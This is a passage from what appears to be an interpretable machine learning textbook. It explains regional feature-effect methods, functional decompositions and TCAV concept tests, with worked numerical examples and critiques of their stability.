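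The method first centres each ICE curve by subtracting the curve's own mean over the grid. Let $c_i(z_k)$ be the centred curve of row $i$ at grid value $z_k$, and $\bar c_A(z_k)$ the average of these curves over a group of rows $A$. The spread within the group, called the risk, is

$$R_j(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{i \in A} \big[c_i(z_k) - \bar c_A(z_k)\big]^2$$

The tree then grows as follows:

1. For every other feature and every possible threshold, divide the rows into a left part and a right part.
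2. Compute $R_j(\text{left}) + R_j(\text{right})$, and keep the split with the lowest total.
3. Repeat inside each part. Stop at a maximum depth, at a minimum number of rows, or when a split's gain is less than a chosen fraction of the gain before it.
4. Draw a PD curve for each final part.

For $x_2$ in the running model, every centred curve is 1 away from the flat average at both grid values. With eight rows, the risk is $8 \times 2 = 16$. Splitting on $x_1$ leaves both kinds of curve in each part, so the total risk stays at $8 + 8 = 16$. Splitting on $x_3$ groups identical curves together and reduces the risk to 0. One regional curve then rises from −1 to +1, and the other falls from +1 to −1.

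The share of the original risk that a split removes also measures the strength of the interaction. Here $x_3$ gets 100%. Unlike $H$, this score doesn't depend on the separate effects of the two features, because the risk contains only interactions.

Herbinger and colleagues applied REPID to a random forest trained on data from 891 *Titanic* passengers to predict who survived. The PD curve for age fell from birth to about 20 and then levelled off. REPID removed 64% of the spread around this curve, with splits on sex accounting for 28 percentage points, passenger class for 17, fare for 13 and port of embarkation for 6. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival dropped steeply between infancy and the twenties. For women who were in the upper or middle class or had paid a high fare, it was high at every age, so the average curve described neither group.

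REPID usually finds different regions for each feature, which makes it hard to describe the whole model. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, generalised it to a method called GADGET, which finds one set of regions for several features by adding up their risks:

$$\min_{\text{split}} \; \sum_{j \in S} \big[R_j(\text{left}) + R_j(\text{right})\big]$$

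Here $S$ is the set of features whose effects the analyst wants to plot. If $S$ contains all three features of the running model, the total risk is 0 + 16 + 16 = 32. Splitting on either $x_2$ or $x_3$ reduces it to 0, so the choice of splitting feature doesn't show which of the two "causes" the interaction.

GADGET can replace ICE curves with the local differences behind ALE or with SHAP values. The choice matters most for correlated features. In one simulation, the effect of $x_1$ was positive or negative depending on the sign of $x_3$. When the two features had a correlation of 0.9, GADGET with ALE split a neural network on $x_3$ first in all 30 runs, compared with 97% of runs with SHAP values and only 70% with ICE curves. At correlations up to 0.7, all three versions split on $x_3$ first in every run. A proof for REPID shows that correlation between the plotted feature and the others doesn't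 affect the splits, but it treats the model as fixed. A fitted network's curves can be erratic where it had no training data, and the splits then follow those errors.

SHAP values have a different weakness. They divide an interaction among all the features involved, so interactions among three or more features produce less spread. In a simulation where a boosted-tree model contained such interactions, GADGET with SHAP values found the second level of splits in 10% of runs. Recomputing the SHAP values inside each region raised this to 87% but took much more computation.

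Any of these versions can produce spurious splits. Herbinger and colleagues screen features beforehand by shuffling the outcomes, refitting the model and recomputing each feature's risk, usually 100 or 200 times. They keep a feature only if its real risk exceeds about 95% of the values from shuffled outcomes. In a simulation where $x_3$ was nearly a copy of $x_2$ and only $x_1$ and $x_2$ interacted, the screen always excluded $x_3$, whereas GADGET without the screen sometimes split on it. But when features are strongly correlated, a rule such as "if the temperature is above 20°C" may actually reflect the season. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) notes that methods of this kind may split on either the interacting feature or one correlated with it.

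The number of regions also affects the result. *Beyond Global Importance* (2026) measures how much a model's sensitivity to its features varies between regions. It found that the result could change a lot when there were only two or three regions, and it recommends starting with five and trying several numbers.

Regions can also reduce disagreements between importance methods, as *GRANITE* (2026) aims to do. For the running model, SAGE gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ half the score they get from leaving each one out and retraining. If both methods use only the rows with $x_3 = +1$, the model is $2x_1 + x_2$, and both give $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ scores of 4, 1 and 0.

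A simpler option is to show the spread around the average curve. *RHALE* adds the standard deviation of the local effects to an ALE curve. The slopes for $x_2$ are +1 and −1, so the curve is flat but the standard deviation is 1, a sign that the average is unreliable. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python package that offers PD, ALE, RHALE and SHAP curves, with regional versions of each. In its example, a neural network predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The individual curves for the hour of the day typically differ from the average curve by 96 rentals. Splitting the data by working day, then by temperature on days off and by year on working days, reduces this to 55. The regional curves have two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days.

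### How much of the model the curves capture

Any model can be written as a constant, plus a separate effect for each feature, plus interactions of two, three and more features:

$$f(x) = g_0 + \sum_j g_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} g_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

This is a functional decomposition. It needs extra rules to be unique, because part of $g_j$ could otherwise be moved into $g_{jk}$. In the standard version for independent features, called functional ANOVA, every term must average to zero over each of its features. Then $g_j$ is the centred PD curve, and $g_{jk}$ is the centred two-feature surface minus the two curves. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances sum to the variance of the model. In the running model, $g_1 = 2x_1$ has a variance of 4, $g_{23} = x_2x_3$ has a variance of 1, and all the other terms are zero, so one-feature curves capture 80% of the model's variance.

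When features are correlated, there are several ways to decompose a model. Second-order ALE and its higher-order versions give one decomposition, and Apley and Zhu prove that its terms also add up to the model exactly. But different decompositions can assign the same behaviour to different terms. For example, the product of two correlated features can have a flat PD curve and a U-shaped ALE curve.

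Szepannek (2019), in *How Much Can We See?*, proposed measuring how well a single PD plot reproduces the predictions. For a set of features $S$, the share is

$$\Upsilon_S = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big[f(x^{(i)}) - \mathrm{PD}_S(x_S^{(i)})\big]^2}{\sum_i \big[f(x^{(i)}) - \bar f\,\big]^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average prediction. The running model gives 0.8 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 0.2 for the surface of $x_2$ and $x_3$. For a random forest fitted to the Boston housing data, the best single plot was the one for the share of poorer residents, at 0.512. The number of rooms reached 0.410, and a surface for the two together reached 0.759. Szepannek needed six features to get to 0.931, and nobody can draw a six-feature plot.

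The two single scores add up to 0.922, more than the surface captures, because correlated features overlap. If two identical columns contribute equally to a prediction, each curve alone has a share of 0.75, so the shares add up to 1.5, although no explanation can capture more than 1. To measure what a set of curves captures together, an analyst has to add the centred curves first and then compare the sum with the predictions.

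Effector does this automatically. In the bicycle example, one curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Regional curves for hour and temperature raised this to 90.2%, with nearly all of the gain coming from the hour splits. Splitting the working-day curve by hour would have added 5.5 percentage points on its own, but nothing once the hour curve had been split, because both splits describe the same interaction. Szepannek says that nobody yet knows what share is enough. Because the share is averaged over all rows, it can also be high when errors are large for a small group.

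### Comparing two populations

Functional decompositions can wrongly explain why two populations have different outcomes. Suppose hospital K has a lower death rate than hospital H. K may treat its patients better, or its patients may be healthier to begin with. For linear models, economists have long separated these two explanations with the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, extended it to other models by comparing the terms of a functional decomposition between the populations. They found that both functional ANOVA and ALE can show a difference in care where none exists.

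Suppose the risk of death, on some suitable scale, is $x_1 + x_2$ in both hospitals, where $x_1$ is the severity of the illness. Severity averages 0 in H and −1 in K, and $x_2$ averages 0 in both. Care is identical, so the difference of −1 in average risk comes entirely from the patients. But functional ANOVA centres each term on its own population. The severity term is $x_1$ in H and $x_1 + 1$ in K, so the comparison wrongly suggests that K's handling of severity raises the risk by 1. The constant term is 1 lower in K. This cancels the error in the total but not in the separate terms, which are the reason for doing the decomposition.

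Hidden interactions cause the same problem for ALE. Suppose the outcome is $x_1x_2$ in both populations, the two features are independent, and $x_2$ averages 0 in H and $\mu$ in K. The slope of the ALE curve for $x_1$ is the average of $x_2$, so the curve is flat in H and has a slope of $\mu$ in K. Two hospitals using the running model could likewise get opposite curves for $x_2$ if $x_3$ is usually +1 in one and usually −1 in the other.

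For discrete features and under smoothness conditions, Quintero and colleagues prove that a decomposition avoids such errors for every pair of populations only if it doesn't depend on how the features are distributed. They conjecture that the same holds for continuous features. An early form of functional ANOVA meets this condition by averaging over a uniform grid of all feature combinations, but many of those combinations may be impossible. Using one reference population for both hospitals also removes the false differences when the two functions are the same. But the analyst then has to run each hospital's model on patients unlike its own, which brings back extrapolation if the two groups have little in common.

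## Testing whether a class depends on a chosen concept

Single pixels mean little to people. A saliency map, which is a heatmap of the important pixels, may highlight a zebra's flank, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to the stripes, the colours or the animal's outline.

Single neurons are not much better units of explanation. Each neuron produces one number per image. Some respond to a single recognisable thing, but others respond to several unrelated ones. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on why this happens. When a network has more properties to represent than neurons, it encodes each property in a combination of neurons, so a property corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations.

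Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used such directions to test whether a class depends on a concept the user chooses. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), needs example images of the concept but no retraining of the network.

### From example images to a score

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random images. Neither set has to come from the training data.
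2. Pick a layer of the network, and record its activations for both sets.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary (its normal vector), pointing towards the concept examples, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV.
5. For each image of the class, compute how fast the class score rises as the activations move in the direction of the CAV.
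6. Report the share of images for which the rate is positive.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons. The striped images have average activations of (4, 5), and the random images have average activations of (1, 1). One simple linear classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two averages, at right angles to the line joining them. The boundary's normal vector is the difference between the averages, (3, 4), and dividing it by its length of 5 gives a CAV of (0.6, 0.8). Moving towards "striped" therefore means raising the first neuron's activation by 0.6 for every 0.8 added to the second's.

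The classifier's accuracy on new images shows whether the layer encodes the concept. In the networks Kim and colleagues studied, classifiers for colours were accurate in every layer, while those for objects and people became more accurate in later layers. But a network can encode stripes without using them to recognise zebras, so step 5 uses the class score.

The gradient of the class score is a list with one number per neuron. Each number is the rate at which the score would rise if that neuron's activation increased slightly and the others stayed the same. If the gradient is (1, 0.5), raising the first neuron by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.01, and raising the second by 0.01 raises it by about 0.005. The directional derivative is the rate when all the neurons change together, in the proportions given by the CAV. Write $f(x)$ for the layer's activations on image $x$, $h_k$ for the rest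 of the network up to the score of class $k$ (before its conversion to a probability), and $v$ for the CAV. The sensitivity of the image to the concept is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

For the gradient (1, 0.5), this is $1 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1$. If $X_k$ is the set of images of the class, the TCAV score is

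$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A score near 1 means moving towards the concept raises the class score for nearly every image, and a score near 0 means it almost never does. A score near 0.5 indicates no consistent direction.

### What counting signs discards

Now suppose the class has five images, and compare two CAVs for the same concept:

| Image | Gradient | Sensitivity, CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity, CAV (0.8, 0.6) |
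|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| B | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| E | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| TCAV score | | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Mean sensitivity | | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The two CAVs are only 16 degrees apart, and both could come from the same striped images. If another random sample had average activations of (0, 2), the difference would be (4, 3) and the CAV (0.8, 0.6). Yet the TCAV score drops from 0.8 to 0.4, which most readers would interpret as a change from a strong positive influence to a weak negative one, but the mean sensitivity rises by a third.

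Images B and E cause the drop. Their sensitivities hardly change, but they go from positive to negative, so the two images no longer count toward the score. Image D's sensitivity rises a lot, but this doesn't affect the score because the image already counted. A sensitivity of exactly zero is treated the same as a negative one.

Kim and colleagues mention that a score could take the sizes of the sensitivities into account, but the mean sensitivity has problems too. It depends on the scale of the activations, so means from different layers are not comparable. A few images with steep gradients can also dominate it, as A and D do here. Reporting both numbers takes no extra work, and if they disagree, the reader can infer that many sensitivities are close to zero or that a few are very large.

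### The significance test

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two random ones. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new set of random images each time, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. The chapter *Detecting Concepts* in Molnar's textbook gives a smaller example with 50 images per set and ten random sets. For the class "zebra" in one layer, "striped" and "zigzagged" passed the test at the 5% level and "dotted" failed.

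Passing the test makes it unlikely that the result came from the particular random images the analyst drew, but the concept's influence may still be weak. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 has a standard error of about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors above 0.5 and passes easily.

The test also can't detect a problem that all the runs share. Every run uses the same concept images, so if the striped examples are all close-ups of fabric, every CAV will point partly towards fabric. Every run also uses the same trained network. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations*, a 2026 case study on detecting an irregular heartbeat, compared five networks trained independently in the same way. Of nine combinations of concept and network depth, three gave consistent results in all five networks, two were inconclusive and four showed signs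 of an unstable direction. A result can therefore be significant for one network and still depend on the random numbers used to start its training.

It is also worth checking the baseline of 0.5, which assumes that no sensitivity is exactly zero. Under that assumption, swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV and turns a score of $p$ into $1 - p$, so random CAVs should average 0.5. If a fifth of the images had zero sensitivity, random CAVs would average 0.4, and a concept with no influence could appear to have a significant negative influence. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing each concept's score with the average score of random CAVs in the same layer.

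As with feature importance, testing many concepts in many layers requires a correction for multiple tests. Kim and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, but they corrected for only two tests.

### Comparing related concepts

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions, so a class's sensitivity to one concept partly shows up in its score for the other. Relative CAVs help to separate them by using images of the competing concepts, rather than random images, as the classifier's negative examples. For "striped", these might be dotted and meshed textures. The CAV then points from those textures towards stripes, and features common to all three tend to cancel out.

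A relative score shows which concept raises the class score more, but not whether either one raises it. If moving towards "striped" lowers a class score slightly and moving towards "dotted" lowers it a lot, the sensitivity for the relative "striped" CAV is positive. The relative score also depends on which competing concepts are chosen. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, so the scores from those experiments are not directly comparable with scores obtained using random negative examples.

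### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers from the mid-2010s. Many results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others exposed biases, with the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron" and one racial group relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had been trained to recognise gender or race. Using only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they also found that "arms" was the most important of the tested concepts for "dumbbell". This agreed with earlier pictures of dumbbells generated from the network itself, which showed an arm attached.

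Agreement with common sense is weak evidence, so the researchers also built a test with an approximately known answer. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each one. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the right class. In the others, each caption had a set probability of being a random word instead. They trained one network on each of the four versions. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both, so the researchers measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to find out which it had learned.

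All four networks classified cabs mainly by the image, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high in each. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image when the captions were less reliable, and the score for the image concept rose too. These results are good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two very different sources of information, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish subtle concepts, because a caption and a cucumber are much easier to separate than, say, two textures on the same animal.

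The researchers then showed saliency maps for two of these networks to 50 online workers, who rated how important the image and the caption were to the model. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment shows that people misread saliency maps, but it did not test how well they would do with TCAV, because the workers saw no TCAV scores.

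The medical experiment used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 (none) to level 4. For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use to diagnose it and a low score to an irrelevant one. For level 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of level 2. The network often mistook level 1 for level 2, and the doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight. The score is consistent with this error, but nobody changed the network to see whether the error would disappear.

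### How much the vector varies

There was little theory about how the random images affect the result until Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) analysed this in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They kept the concept examples fixed and increased the number of random examples, $N$. For several kinds of classifier, they proved under mild conditions that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, so doubling $N$ halves it. The variance of a single input's sensitivity falls at the same rate. Their experiments with images, tables, text and models that combine images with text confirmed the rate.

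For a given amount of computing time, the simplest method gave the steadiest CAV. This method takes the difference between the two average activations, as in the two-neuron example. FastCAV, by Schmalwasser and colleagues, instead takes the vector from the average of all the activations to the average of the concept examples. The overall average lies on the line between the two group averages, so both methods give the same vector after scaling to length 1.

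FastCAV was on average 46.4 times faster, and up to 63.6 times faster, than the usual linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM). For one large recent network with about 900,000 activations per layer, it took 6 seconds per CAV, compared with 302 for the SVM. For another, the SVM calculations would have taken more than four days in total, so the researchers left them out. FastCAV separated concept images from random ones slightly more accurately than the SVM in all but one of the networks where the two could be compared.

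Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between CAVs, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. When they changed only the random images, FastCAV's vectors for a concept had an average similarity of 0.60 to 0.83, depending on the network. For the SVM it was only 0.22 to 0.45, partly because its training procedure is itself random. The similarity between a FastCAV vector and an SVM vector was 0.81 to 0.90. Vectors this similar can still give different TCAV scores, as in the five-image example, where the two CAVs have a similarity of 0.96 but scores of 0.8 and 0.4. A better reason to trust FastCAV as a replacement is that the two methods gave similar TCAV scores and concept rankings in the cases the researchers compared. For the class "ladybug", for instance, both put "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged" in later layers.

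### Why more data does not settle a borderline score

When Wenkmann and Garreau increased the number of random images, the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off, even though a steadier vector should give a steadier score.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, explain this with a simple model. Let the estimated sensitivity of one input vary normally around its true value $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2/N$. Here $N$ is the number of examples behind the CAV. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the probability of a positive vote is

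$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

If $\mu$ is above zero, the probability of a positive vote approaches 1 as $N$ grows. If $\mu$ is exactly zero, the probability is ½ for every $N$, so the vote stays random however precise the CAV becomes. If $\mu$ is close to zero, the vote eventually becomes consistent, but this can take an impractical amount of data. For example, if $\mu$ is a hundredth of $\sigma$, the probability is 54% with 100 examples and still only 84% with 10,000.

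The random signs don't average out over the class, because every image uses the same CAV. In the five-image example, suppose the CAV approaches (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two estimates, as data is added. The gradients of images B and E are at right angles to this vector, so their true sensitivity is zero. But a CAV estimated from any real sample leans slightly towards one neuron or the other. If it leans towards the second, both images have positive sensitivity and the score is 0.8, and if it leans towards the first, both have negative sensitivity and the score is 0.4.

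Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random images into several smaller sets, computing a score for each and averaging the scores. With $s$ independent runs, the variance of the average falls as $1/s$. Schnoor and colleagues argue against splitting because each CAV then uses fewer examples. This makes the sign of each input's derivative along the CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. An input whose derivative is positive in 98% of large samples would have a positive derivative in only 81% of samples a fifth of the size.

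Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses all the examples for one CAV and replaces the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}^{(\kappa)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of images in the class, and $\tau_i$ is the standard error of image $i$'s sensitivity, which comes from the estimated covariance of the CAV. A sensitivity many standard errors above zero counts as almost 1, while one close to zero counts as about ½. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharp the transition is, and an extremely large $\kappa$ gives ordinary TCAV. With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming all values were equally plausible beforehand. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as the average of $s$ runs and, under the normal model, no more variance.

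If each component of the CAV in the example varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the gradual scores with $\kappa = 1$ are 0.67 and 0.53, instead of 0.8 and 0.4. With a very large sample, when only images B and E are still undecided, the standard deviation of the score from one sample to the next is:

| Method | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| One CAV, ordinary votes | 0.20 |
| Five runs, averaged | 0.09 |
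| One CAV, gradual votes, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.12 |
| One CAV, gradual votes, $\kappa = ½$ (matching five runs) | 0.07 |

Gradual votes shrink the jumps but don't remove them. More data would not lower any of these figures, because the standard error $\tau_i$ shrinks at the same rate as the sensitivity. The score with $\kappa = 1$ is also less steady than the average of five runs, so its advantage is that it can be read as a probability.

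Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redrawn samples per setting. The version that matches five runs had the lowest variance, and ordinary TCAV had the highest. The rankings of the concepts hardly changed, so gradual votes matter mainly for interpreting a single score. They also can't correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction. Some attributes are common in some species and rare in others, so a CAV for an attribute may partly represent the species. Balancing the reference examples by species sometimes considerably changed the share of images with positive sensitivity.

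### Different layers, different answers

A CAV belongs to one layer, and there is no standard rule for choosing the layer. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether a vector in one layer can have exactly the same effect on the network as a vector in a later layer. This would require that adding the earlier vector to any activations always adds the later vector to the later layer's activations. Ordinary networks don't work like that, for example because many neurons replace negative values with zero. Raising such a neuron's input from −1 to 0 doesn't change its output, but raising it from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. Nicolson and colleagues prove that an exact match is possible only if the part of the network between the layers is a linear function plus a function whose output stays the same whenever the earlier vector is added to its input, which is very unlikely.

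TCAV scores from different layers can therefore disagree even when the concept is easy to detect in every layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the concept classifiers for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in all the layers tested. Yet the TCAV scores from one late layer suggested that stripes raise the model's scores for "tiger" and "leopard", while those from earlier layers suggested no sensitivity to stripes. Nicolson and colleagues counted how often scores from different layers fell on opposite sides of the random baseline, for 16 concepts and 6 classes. The layers split evenly in 2.1% of cases, and in 14% at least a quarter of them disagreed with the majority. Most conclusions would therefore be the same in most layers, but an analyst who tests only one layer can't tell whether theirs would be.

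*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) combines the layers instead of choosing among them. It compresses the CAVs from all layers to the same length, trains a network to align those that represent the same concept, and merges them into one global vector. It then translates that vector back into each layer and computes TCAV scores as usual. For the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation of the score across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019 for the concept "dotted" and from 0.185 to 0.042 for "striped". The average score for "striped" only fell from 0.78 to 0.70.

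Much of this agreement comes from the merging step, which is trained to minimise the variance of the TCAV scores across layers. Low variance shows that the training worked, but not that the scores are right. If the network uses stripes only in its late layers, the merged vector will hide that. He and colleagues also altered the example images for "dotted" so that one layer's activations resembled those for "striped". In that layer, the ordinary score rose from 0.52 to 0.96 and the merged score from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, however, the merged score rose from 0.37 to 0.53, crossing 0.5.

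### Checking what the vector represents

The label on a CAV is the analyst's name for a set of images, and the vector may also represent something else. Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated this with Elements, a dataset of artificial images in which they controlled the shape, colour and texture of every object. In one version, triangles were the only red shapes. They trained a network on it and tested the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and triangles. "Red" also got a high TCAV score. The network had correctly classified every striped triangle in the test images, whatever its colour, so it probably wasn't using red. The CAV for "red" partly represented "triangle" because every red shape in the training data was a triangle.

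A table of cosine similarities between the CAVs can reveal such overlaps. When red and triangles were not associated in the data, their CAVs had no positive similarity. When they always occurred together, the similarity was almost as high as that of "red" with itself. Each object had only one colour, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green", and the CAVs for different colours often had negative similarities.

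The choice of negative examples can change the meaning of a CAV just as much. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested signs that doctors look for, such as irregular blood vessels. With random skin images as negative examples, the classifiers for these signs were only 50–65% accurate. With images that lacked the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%, and many of the TCAV scores looked convincing. Irregular features scored high for melanoma across layers, as a doctor would expect. But in the similarity table, concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, often had the most similar CAVs. This is probably because they shared negative examples, so both vectors pointed away from images without the sign. The researchers concluded that neither set of scores for these signs was meaningful, although the scores were significant,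 consistent and medically plausible.

They also recommend checking where in the image a CAV applies. A convolutional network processes an image as a grid, and each grid position has its own part of the CAV. The length of that part shows how much the position contributes. For "dark corners", a feature of some skin photographs, the largest contributions in early layers came from the corners, as they should. For "dark borders", they came mostly from the top edge, so the CAV represented borders elsewhere poorly. Randomly flipping the example images improved the classifier's accuracy but hardly changed this pattern.

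An analyst can also test whether a class depends on a concept's position. Nicolson and colleagues made separate CAVs for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, the score for left-hand stripes was high, while the score for right-hand stripes often did not differ significantly from the baseline.

These checks can show that a CAV is unsuitable, but a CAV that passes them still only describes how the class score responds to a tiny change in the activations. Experiments that change or remove the concept are needed to test whether it drives the prediction. The user also has to think of the concept, unless a program searches for concepts.

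### What to record

A TCAV score can't be reproduced from the names of the concept and the class. Four choices have to accompany it:

- Examples: keep the images themselves, both positive and negative, because they are the only exact definition of the concept. Record their number and source. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 per concept, and Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for a popular software library, uses texture sets of 120.
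- Layer: list every layer tested, including those where the concept failed the significance test, with the classifier's accuracy on new images in each.
- Classifier: give its type and settings. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the regularisation, the optimiser and the scaling of the activations all affect how much the CAV varies for a given number of examples.
- Number of runs: give the number and size of the random sets, whether they share images, and the spread of the scores as well as their average. State the baseline and any correction for multiple tests, and keep runs with new random images separate from runs with a retrained network.

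## Finding the concepts a model uses without naming them first

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has already thought of. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) instead searched an image classifier for the concepts behind each class. For "basketball", the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. The researchers then checked 50 training images of the class and found jerseys in 48. An analyst choosing concepts to test might have picked the ball and the hoop and never learned about the jerseys.

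To search for concepts, a program extracts candidate directions from a layer's activations, then scores how important each one is for a class. A person or a language model then names the directions. A direction can be easy to name even if it has no influence on the class, and the name given to an important direction may be wrong.

### Clustering pieces of images

The method Ghorbani and colleagues developed, automated concept-based explanation (ACE), handles one class at a time:

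1. Take about 50 images of the class and cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces range from textures to whole objects.
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the space around it with grey, and record its activations in a late layer.
3. Group the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of 25 centres. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre.
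4. Discard clusters that have few members or come from only a few images.
5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, with its segments as the concept examples.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on the Inception V3 classifier, using 100 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When people saw six segments, one of which came from a different concept, they found the odd one out 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that humans had labelled by hand. The five most important concepts were enough for the network to reach about 80% of its original accuracy. Ghorbani and colleagues also scattered pieces of the top four concepts at random on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, including "zebra", the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, so its predictions for those classes depended little on how the parts were arranged.

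ACE can return the same concept several times. For one class, it returned calm, wavy and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. It also misses anything that doesn't occupy a patch of the image, such as the number of objects.

### How much the concepts explain together

Ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still leave most of a model's behaviour unexplained. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measured how much accuracy survives when the model sees only the concepts. They first compute how closely an input's activations align with each concept direction, setting small values to zero. A small additional network $g$ then rebuilds the layer's activations from these concept scores, $v_C(x)$, and the rest of the original network, $h$, makes its prediction from the result.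 The completeness of a set of concepts $C$ is

$$\eta(C) = \frac{\max_g \mathrm{acc}\big[h(g(v_C(x)))\big] - r}{\mathrm{acc}[f(x)] - r}$$

where $\mathrm{acc}$ is accuracy, $f$ is the original network and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time and the concepts alone give 86%, the completeness is 0.36/0.40, or 0.9.

ConceptSHAP divides this total among the concepts using the Shapley formula. Suppose one concept alone has a completeness of 0.6, another alone has 0.4, and the two together have 0.9. The first concept contributes 0.6 if it is added before the other and 0.5 if it is added after, so its share is the average, 0.55. The other concept's share is 0.35.

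The method can credit concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose a model answers yes when exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each is present half the time. Knowing only one concept predicts the answer no better than guessing, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0. The pair has a completeness of 1, and each concept gets a 0.5 share of it. This is the same kind of interaction as $x_2x_3$ in the running model. TCAV could give both concepts an uninformative score near 0.5.

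Yeh and colleagues also search for directions that maximise completeness, with extra terms that keep each direction close to real examples and far from the other directions. On a classifier of film reviews, they found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. The ConceptSHAP values should add up to the same number, but the published ones (0.306, 0.280, 0.174 and 0.141) add up to only 0.90. The concept with the largest value was mild criticism, with frequent words like "not" and "even". Adding phrases from this concept to the end of reviews lowered the average predicted score from 0.52 to 0.36, but adding phrases from the second concept, which was harsher, lowered it to 0.10. As with ordinary features, the concept that contributes most to accuracy may not be the one that changes the output most.

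A high completeness score shows that the concepts contain enough information to classify the inputs, but not that the original network uses that information, because the score compares predictions with the true labels and $g$ is trained to make those predictions as accurate as possible. A large enough set of arbitrary directions can also preserve most of the information in a layer, so a high score is informative only when the set is small.

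### Discovery as dictionary learning

Each segment in ACE belongs to exactly one cluster, so a piece showing both stripes and grass has to count as one or the other. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, allow mixtures. They use plain rectangular crops, because networks often see crops during training and grey-filled segments can introduce artefacts. They then apply non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes each crop's activations as a sum of a few shared directions in different amounts, with no negative numbers anywhere. If the rows of $A$ are the activations of the crops, the method solves

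$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0} \|A - UV^{\top}\|_F^2$$

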